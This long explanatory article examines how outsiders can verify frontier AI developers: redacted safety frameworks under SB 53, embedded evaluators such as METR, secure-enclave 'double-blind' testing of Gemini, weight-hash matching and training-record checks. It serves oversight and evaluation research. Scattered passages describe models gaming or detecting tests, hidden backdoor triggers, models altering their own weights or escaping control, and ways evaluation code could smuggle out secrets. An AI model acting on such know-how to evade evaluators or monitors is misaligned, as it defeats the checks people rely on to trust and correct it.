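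No official approves the redactions before publication. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally, normally every three months, and developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days. But SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the unredacted framework or test a model. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation and could probably obtain the hidden text in the process, but would first have to suspect a problem in a passage they hadn't read.

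Employees are most likely to raise that suspicion. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they tell the authorities about violations or a substantial danger. It probably does not protect evaluators from outside organisations, even if they work in the same office and read the same files.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies ways to verify the companies' claims. The report calls the law a critical first step, but recommends that California strengthen its system of outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

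That fairly describes the law's purpose, but the law relies much more on trust than on verification. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 with a simple solution, under which state officials could read a developer's safety plan on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Later amendments brought New York's law closer to California's. Letting one official read the redacted passages would reduce a developer's secrecy very little, and it would give readers a reason to believe the explanations.

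### A review framework that few people have read

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. The government has kept the framework secret. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials finished it by 1 August and then previewed it to selected technology companies. They generally left out smaller companies and those that publish their models.

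More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation, two advocacy groups, led the campaign. They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, who know what reviewers will look for while others have to guess. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

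A government can have good reasons to keep part of a review secret. If reviewers test whether a model can attack a power grid, publishing the test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish which models it reviews, what developers must hand over, who sees the material and what happens if a model does badly. Drug companies know the equivalent rules before they apply to the FDA.

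The administration decides who may read the framework. Nobody outside the selected group knows what the reviewers are supposed to determine, so outsiders cannot tell whether protecting trade secrets prevents the review from achieving its purpose. Congress could require publication, and a records request to an agency that holds a copy might succeed, but both would take time.

Another weakness of voluntary review is that a developer can stop cooperating. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The company still works with Britain's AI Security Institute, but British evaluators have no equivalent of Article 92.

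### Source code in trade agreements

Trade agreements can limit what a regulator may demand from a foreign company. American software makers feared that governments, particularly China's, would demand their source code in return for market access and then pass it to local rivals. Trade negotiators responded with clauses that forbid such demands.

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, has one of the broadest restrictions on requiring access to source code. A government may not require access to a foreign company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. Regulators and courts may still order a company to preserve its code and hand it over for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, provided they protect it from unauthorised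 disclosure.

Much depends on the meaning of "specific". If Canadian officials suspected that an American chatbot was encouraging teenagers to harm themselves, they could demand the code. A Canadian rule requiring every developer to deposit its code before selling a model would look very much like the condition of sale that the clause forbids. Routine inspections fall in between, because a regulator could call each one specific, but the company's home government might disagree.

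The main Pacific trade agreement, the CPTPP, has no comparable exception for regulators in its source-code article, but that article covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for protecting human life, might also help a regulator. The agreement between the EU and Britain makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators who protect "public safety with regard to users online". That wording would cover a chatbot used by the public, but it is much less clear that it would cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

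None of these three clauses mentions weights. A regulator could reasonably argue that the clauses do not prevent it from demanding them, because weights are produced by training and are not source code written by programmers. A company could reply that the weights are part of its software and reveal more than the code does. The dispute would go to a panel of trade arbitrators, who could overrule the regulator but might know little about AI.

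The United States has become less keen on these clauses. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for one in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that it needed room to regulate technology companies at home. Negotiators left the clause out of the text they settled on in July 2024. The existing agreements remain in force, so an AI inspection law should require each request to have a purpose that fits their exceptions, and should include a duty to keep the code safe.

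### The terms for evaluators inside companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic would grant this access voluntarily, whereas the bank supervisors Amodei cited as a precedent have theirs by law.

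The arrangement began the next month with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. Six METR employees got company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto publication, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, with less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

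In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (2026) announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI says outside testers had already been examining early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that they tested GPT-5 for dangers including deceiving people and undermining oversight.

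A right to request a delay is weaker than a right to impose one, but an organisation that hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse. A delay can matter a great deal, because a warning that arrives six weeks after a model's release is of little use to customers who have already built the model into their products.

In both arrangements, the company decides what is confidential. The evaluator can object to a redaction, presumably even in public, but nobody can order the company to restore the passage. The EU's drug regulator, by contrast, makes the final decision on the redactions that companies propose.

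### Minders and rival laboratories

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both people were anonymous. The talks were also still changing, so the companies may not have got the control they asked for.

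The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One proposal would have a company's employees watch the embedded team while it worked. Another would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a second company at the same time.

Escorts are normal in weapons inspections. At an AI company, an escort could keep evaluators away from unrelated secrets and help them find what they need. But employees may be less frank about a safety problem with a colleague listening, and the company would learn which questions the evaluators were asking. Bank examiners can speak to staff without an escort. An AI company that wants escorts present should at least let evaluators hold some interviews without one.

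The limit on working for rivals is easier to defend for individuals than for whole organisations. Someone who works at both Anthropic and OpenAI might accidentally reveal a secret, for example by asking an unusually well-informed question. But few organisations have the skills for this work, and one that sees several companies can notice when a practice at one is much worse than at the others. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any limit evidently doesn't cover the whole organisation.

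Another of Reuters' sources, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be evidence of how dangerous a model is, which leads to arguments and redactions. A training method, for example, may explain both why a model performs so well and why it has learned to hide its mistakes.

The companies have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, someone tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither incident gave the attackers sensitive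 information, but it considered both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

### How much the companies have redacted

METR had reviewed AI companies' confidential evidence before any company let it work on site, and its early reviews caused few problems over secrecy. METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and found the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. That report had five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property.

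For that review, METR asked how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the public explanation was right, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them were relevant to METR's disagreements with the report. The questions are sensible, and the last is close to the accommodation test, since the public loses very little if the redacted passages have nothing to do with the disputed conclusions.

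METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the method to four companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved what METR could disclose publicly. Except where METR noted otherwise, it did not have to remove anything important to its conclusions.

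Secrecy became a much bigger problem when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that using AI in research accounted for most of the speedup.

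Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

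The difference probably comes from the question METR was asking. An evaluator can judge whether a company watches its models for sabotage without learning how it trains them. But to find out why research is speeding up, an evaluator needs to know which methods produced the improvement, and competitors want to know that too. A larger speed-up makes the evidence for it more valuable to rivals and strengthens the company's case for hiding it.

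The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but put the gain at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

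METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR probably couldn't have said this with much confidence if it had read only the public version of the risk report.

The arrangement allowed METR to reach its finding but denied everyone else most of their ability to check it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Readers who might have interpreted the evidence differently have no way to try. This matters more at an AI company than at a bank, because bank supervisors can act on secret evidence by issuing orders or fines. METR can't order Anthropic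 to do anything and influences the company mainly by publishing what it finds.

A company can leave sensitive evidence out of its report from the start, without the visible gap that a redaction leaves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that an earlier Anthropic report relied on evidence the company had not made public, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. A rule that covers only redactions gives companies a reason to write vaguer reports. Evaluators should be free to describe important omissions in the same way as redactions.

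### Why access is not evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which the Washington think tank Brookings published after the companies' promises in September, discusses how to ensure that outside access produces useful results. The examiners inside JPMorgan in 2012 had access and still missed the gaps in its reports. An evaluator with a staff badge could likewise miss a training run that nobody mentions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. A repeatable test lets a second evaluator check the first one's work, which is difficult if the first can only report an overall impression of secret documents.

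In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises a more basic doubt about inspecting AI companies. Auditors compare a claim with an agreed standard, but Cotra points out that none exists for the risk that people will lose control of AI. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a company's tests may simply have learned to pass them. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

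The best argument against relying on evaluators' private judgement is that researchers need to see evidence about AI models to work out what counts as a dangerous one, whereas people could agree on what counts as nerve agent without seeing a reactor's recipe. Companies wouldn't have to publish everything, because researchers can use safety test results without knowing the training methods behind them, much as doctors can use trial results without knowing how a drug company runs its factory.

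Others doubt that the evaluators are independent enough, since the companies choose them. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Some METR employees have close friends at AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thought an accountant with similar ties would have to refuse the audit.

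METR disclosed the social ties itself and has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, so its closeness to the company has not stopped it from criticising. The point about revocable access is much harder to answer, because a company that can end an inspection doesn't need to win arguments about individual redactions. It can wait for the contract to run out and choose a friendlier evaluator, perhaps without saying that it disliked the last report. A law could remove that option by requiring large developers to have an evaluator and to get a regulator's approval before changing it.

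Members of the British Parliament have since tried to see what Anthropic removed from METR's report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to the company on 27 November, and Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. In the reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), White declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

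Byrne replied the same day. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but saw no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. The letter asked for the report by 11 December.

The request is reasonable, but Anthropic has some reason to be nervous about it. In November 2018, another Commons committee made an American businessman visiting London hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and published many of them less than two weeks later. Members could ease that concern by reading the report at Anthropic's London office and leaving without copies, as American bank examiners now do with some of the most sensitive documents they review. Anthropic would still have to agree, because the committee has little practical power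 to compel a company that keeps its records in California.

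## Testing a hidden model inside a secure enclave

Testing a secret AI model is harder than reviewing a secret report, which a committee can read at a company's office and leave without a copy. Somebody has to run the model on a computer, and whoever controls the computer can normally see both the model and the test questions. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip designed to hide both from the machine's operator by keeping data encrypted in memory. Google announced in August 2026 that outside evaluators had used one to test a private Gemini model.

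### Secret questions and secret weights

Most outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They usually do this through the developer's own interface, so the developer's computers receive every question in plain text. The questions can then end up, even by accident, in the training data for the next model, which may score well by remembering the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined.

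A developer can promise not to record the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify that it kept the promise. For the same reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and not on their fully private set.

Bucknall and colleagues compare a developer that tunes its model to a known test with Volkswagen. Volkswagen's cars used software to detect the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and they polluted more at all other times. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluator is at work.

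Keeping the test secret from the developer limits how much the developer can help. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. But an evaluator can discuss its methods with the developer without revealing the questions.

The evaluator could keep its questions secret by running the model on its own computers, but it would need a copy of the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights for this purpose. Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the weights hidden, but Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues say in *Attestable Audits* (2025) that proofs about running a model are orders of magnitude slower than other methods. Bucknall and colleagues say that the existing proposals for such proofs let the developer see the whole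 audit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) also rules out computing on data that stays encrypted, because the technique can't yet handle large models. The weights and questions therefore have to be readable somewhere while the model runs, and an enclave confines them to protected hardware.

### From the chip's keys to a signed report

The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, a forger can imitate the chip and the system fails.

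Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a second, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops. A technician at the data centre who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

Encrypting the memory doesn't stop software inside the enclave from sending the data to somebody else. The enclave therefore runs a stripped-down operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and tightly restricts what its programs can send out. So that users can check that the machine is running this software, the enclave gives them an attestation, a signed report of what it has loaded. As the machine starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the evaluation program. The chip signs the resulting list of hashes, which would be different if any line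 of code in the stack had changed.

Each user includes a new random number in its request for a report, and the report must repeat it, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. Only that enclave can decrypt data encrypted with the key.

A list of hashes means little unless users know which software produced it. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file, and therefore the same hash. An evaluator can compile the code itself or rely on somebody it trusts to do so. The chip maker's lowest-level code is secret, so users can't check it this way. However, it is identical for every customer, which makes it hard for a data centre to use it against one of them.

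Banks that want to add up their secret property loans could use an enclave instead of exchanging random numbers. Each bank would first check that the enclave was running a published program that adds the figures, prints the total and deletes everything, then send in its own figure. The calculation is simpler, but the banks have to trust the chip.

### Approving code that neither side can fully read

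In an AI evaluation, each side usually supplies its own code, so a published program for adding numbers isn't enough. The developer's program runs the model, and the evaluator's program sends it questions and may score the answers. Either program can contain trade secrets.

Trask and colleagues coordinate the two sides with PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined. One party rents the enclave and can switch it off but can't see inside. Both parties then check the attestation. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party supplies a mock version of its model or test, with invented content in the right format, so the other can write code that works with it.

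Each side uploads its program and its secret data, then reads and approves the other's program. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved. It then releases the result to whichever party they agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

A developer may be willing to show most of its program but not the lines that reveal how the model is built. It can black out those lines, and a tool checks that they use only operations from an approved list. The list might allow adding and multiplying arrays of numbers but not opening a network connection or writing a file. The evaluator doesn't learn how the model is built, but it learns that the hidden lines cannot send its questions out of the enclave. The evaluator can black out parts of its own program under the same rule. The settlement at Brazil's enrichment plant similarly let inspectors see the pipes around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges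 themselves.

The results can still leak secrets. An evaluator's hidden code might disguise a few of the model's weights as the last decimal places of a score. A dozen rounded scores can hide almost no data, but thousands of pages of answers could hide a lot. The two sides should therefore agree on the size, format and recipients of the results. The evaluator's questions are safest if the developer receives no results from the enclave.

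### The Gemini pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the test on Google's behalf. "Double-blind" here means that the evaluator can't see the weights and the developer can't see the questions. Two organisations separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test produced by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. The pilot used prompts from a separate reserve that no model had ever processed. They tested whether the model would help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, violent crime or self-harm, or produce hate speech. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about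 content that would be harmful in Singapore.

In the AVERI test, the enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. AVERI encrypted the questions, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which its staff then judged. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers in either test.

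Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure but not about the model's safety. It shows that a large developer's lawyers and security staff will put a commercial model into an enclave for outsiders to test, which nobody had shown before.

The paper says the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from measurements in the pilot. Other tests have found larger slowdowns. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured a 35% to 63% drop in the rate at which a newer Nvidia chip, the H200, produced text. The drop was smaller when the chip handled more requests at once. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report slowdowns of 7% and 11% for two ordinary set-ups, though they work for Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services.

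The figures vary because programs differ in how they move data between the graphics chip and the main processor. The graphics chip runs at nearly full speed inside an enclave, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it passes between the two. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports tests with the same result. Sending data back and forth constantly slows a program much more than sending it in large batches. Even if an enclave tripled the running time, the delay would hardly matter for a one-off safety test, but it would be very expensive for a service with millions of users.

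Trask and colleagues acknowledge three more serious limitations of the pilot. Google's program for running Gemini contained proprietary operations that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so nobody could fully inspect the code or restrict it to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The operating system's source code is open, but outsiders can't reproduce the finished files because Google's private signing keys go into each build. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

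Google therefore made the model, ran the data centre and vouched for the enclave. Enclaves are meant to protect users from the data centre's operator, but here the operator was the company that wasn't supposed to see the questions. The arrangement probably prevents accidental leaks into training data, which are the most common worry, but it would offer much weaker protection against a developer determined to read the test. Nothing suggests that Google tried to, but a regulator couldn't rely on that.

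### The 2024 rehearsal

An earlier trial had the opposite weakness. It used a neutral data centre but involved no real secrets. In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and what was then Britain's AI Safety Institute rehearsed an evaluation on Microsoft's cloud. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's private models. Five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

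| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 AVERI pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, private |
| Questions | Five rows of public data | Unused private prompts |
| Data centre | Microsoft | Google |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
| Developer's code | Fully visible to the evaluator | Partly hidden, not fully checked |

The rehearsal took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on the code. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still considered legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

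A better test would combine a private model with private questions in a data centre that neither side owns. Google might hesitate to put its weights in a competitor's building, but enclaves are sold in large part to protect weights from the building's owner.

### Who has to be trusted

Even in a neutral data centre, the guarantee assumes that the chip maker and the cloud company don't work together against the user. If the chip maker gave the cloud company its signing keys, the cloud company could forge attestations. Both companies would risk losing customers if anybody found out, so the assumption is reasonable for most commercial evaluations. It is weaker if a government can order both to cooperate, which is a particular concern between rival states.

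The hardware also has to resist tampering. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) notes that enclaves remain vulnerable to attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use, and researchers have defeated some enclaves by getting physical access to the machine.

Mistakes in setting up an enclave can be just as damaging. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the firm's review of enclaves that Meta built to process private messages with AI. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In some cases the system accepted data that the attestation didn't cover, so an attacker could have changed what the enclave did while its signed report still looked correct. Meta fixed 16 problems before launch and partly fixed four more. The eight it left unfixed were minor.

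The review is encouraging in that it found faults in Meta's implementation and not in the basic idea. But Meta has many security engineers and still needed outsiders to find these mistakes. A small evaluator would struggle to do such a review for every test. Regulators could pay for a thorough review of one standard enclave, which evaluators could then reuse.

### Matching the tested model to the one in use

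An attestation shows what ran in the enclave, but not which model the developer offers its customers. The evaluator could ask the tested model and the commercial one the same questions and compare their answers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that this comparison cannot prove they are the same model. The two might give different answers only on a few dangerous subjects.

Comparing hashes of the model weights is a better check. The evaluation enclave can hash the weights and include the hash in the signed result. The developer then runs the commercial model in an enclave too, and that enclave reports the hash of the weights it has loaded. If the hashes match, the weights are the same, and neither enclave has revealed them.

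Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype of such a system. The auditor loads an encrypted test into an enclave, and the developer loads an encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record linking the hashes of the model, the test and the result. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave runs it only if its hash matches the published record, and signs each answer to link it to the audited model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court to show that an accident involved the version auditors had approved.

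The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model in an Amazon enclave that could use only ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. Processing 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics chip.

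By the paper's prices, using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using a graphics chip. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary is for ordinary processors without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from using those processors, and the enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on graphics chips to bring the total down to about five times the normal cost, and the measurements on Nvidia's chips suggest it could be even lower.

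Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, which they did by storing each weight less precisely. A separate signed record proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. A regulator that tested only the compressed model would have limited evidence about the full one.

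Requiring hashes to match may also be too strict for everyday use. A developer that adjusts its model every week would get a new hash each time, even if the change made no difference to safety. Regulators would need a rule about which changes require a new test. The rule would also have to cover the developer's standing instructions to the model and any filters on its answers, because these can change the model's behaviour without affecting the weights.

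The fingerprint is much less useful if the developer doesn't run its commercial model in an enclave, because the evaluator knows which weights it tested but has to trust the developer's claim that customers get the same ones. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that developers keep signed fingerprints of every checkpoint, along with the data sources, settings and test results for each. These records would help an inspector trace a substitution later, but only if the developer had recorded the substitution honestly.

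### Many chips and busy agents

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fit on a single chip, but the largest models are too big for one. A model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each weight takes up one byte, and the H100 in the pilot has 80. The weights alone would need 13 of these chips, and the enclave would have to protect the connections between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of those connections out of their design.

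Engineers have since made progress with larger models. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a test on Tinfoil's platform that ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion weights, across eight H200 chips. Clusters of many machines are still a problem. The organisers of the 2024 rehearsal warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a private model is built, even if every message is encrypted.

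AI agents are harder to test in an enclave because they work by using other software. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent would break into a company's network when told to collect some data. The agent needs a web browser, a command line and a network to attack, but the enclave is secure largely because it cuts off outside connections. The evaluator could build an imitation network inside the enclave, which would suit many tests of hacking skill. But nobody can imitate the whole internet, and a capable model might notice that its surroundings are fake.

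*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) finds that existing enclave systems for running models are most relevant to how an agent takes in information and plans. The agent's actions are a separate problem, because an enclave cannot control a website that receives the agent's messages.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain dangerous models during such tests. If a model altered its own weights or the software around it, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But in the procedure they describe, the enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads, so it might not detect later changes. To detect them, it would have to keep checking the software while the model ran.

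### Looking inside the model

Some evaluations need more than the model's answers. A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, might have given a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret phrase. An evaluator who doesn't know the phrase could ask a million questions without triggering it. *AI Integrity* argues that evaluators with access to the weights can often find backdoors that outside questioning misses.

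Evaluators can study a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while answering a question. They can also change these numbers to see how the answer changes, a technique called steering. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings to find hidden risks. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain, where Farrell works, has since designed an enclave system that allows some of this work and monitors what evaluators take out.

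In the GLM-5.1 trial of that system, the model ran 33% slower when engineers read its activations inside the enclave than when they did the same work without one. A second set-up was 38% slower. Normally, the graphics chip can replay a recorded sequence of hundreds of operations on a single instruction. The tool that copies the activations can't work with these recordings, so the main processor has to send every instruction separately across the encrypted connection. When the engineers switched off the recordings without using the tool, the slowdown was almost the same. Recording all the layers except the ones under study could therefore recover much of the lost speed.

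Deciding what evaluators may take out of the enclave is a bigger obstacle than speed. A single long answer can produce millions of activation values, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that outsiders might be able to use them to reconstruct parts of the model. The developer would be safer if the evaluator analysed the activations inside the enclave and took out only a conclusion, such as a score for how strongly the model appears to recognise that it is being tested.

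Having both sides approve each program works well when evaluators know in advance what they want to measure. But researchers looking for a hidden behaviour often don't, so they write new code after seeing each result. If each approval took 27 minutes, as it did in the rehearsal, 20 attempts would take nine hours of meetings. The developer could instead approve a set of tools once and let the evaluator combine them freely, with a limit on the total data that leaves the enclave.

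Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, raises similar difficulties. An evaluator may fine-tune a model to check whether it has dangerous abilities that its safety training has only hidden. The altered copy might be more dangerous than the original, so the enclave should destroy it after the test. Training also needs much more memory than answering questions, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes running the whole process in an enclave as impractical for large models. None of the three trials included it. For now, to fine-tune a leading private model, an evaluator needs the developer to run the training on the developer's own computers, where the developer can see the evaluator's data.

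## Checking training records that stay hidden

A large model's full training run does not fit inside an enclave, so an inspector who wants to know how a company trained the model depends on records the company kept during training. Researchers have proposed two main ways to check these records without exposing them. A trusted machine can repeat randomly chosen parts of the training, or the developer can produce a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the rules.

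### What inspectors may ask about training

Some laws depend on how much computation a training run used. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of about 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, and California's law applies above 10^26. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out a formula that cloud providers could use to report each customer's total:

computation = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

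Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 90 days at 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed. The total is 3.1 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

An inspector can count chips and read billing records without seeing weights or data, but utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips reached, is harder to check. If the developer reported 10% instead of 40%, the computing total would fall to 0.8 × 10^25, and the 10% would not look impossible. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports runs of the same model design on the same eight chips at 40.5% of peak speed with ordinary software and at 5.9% with software designed for exact repeatability.

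Other rules might forbid certain data, such as stolen medical records, or require safety tests at particular points in training. Whatever the rule, the inspector also has to know that the weights came from the training run that the records describe. Otherwise a developer could submit one model's compliant records with another model's weights.

### Repeating random parts of the run

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) described a scheme in which a developer hashes its training records and an outsider later chooses which batches of data to check. Jia and colleagues developed a similar idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who copied the final weights would not have the checkpoints saved during training, and faking them should take at least as much computing as honest training.

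Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapted the method to laws that limit computation. Later that year, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defined proof-of-training-data as any procedure a developer uses to convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. Researchers have since given more attention to models already in use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, listed evidence about training as a direction for future work. Several new systems for checking training appeared in the following months.

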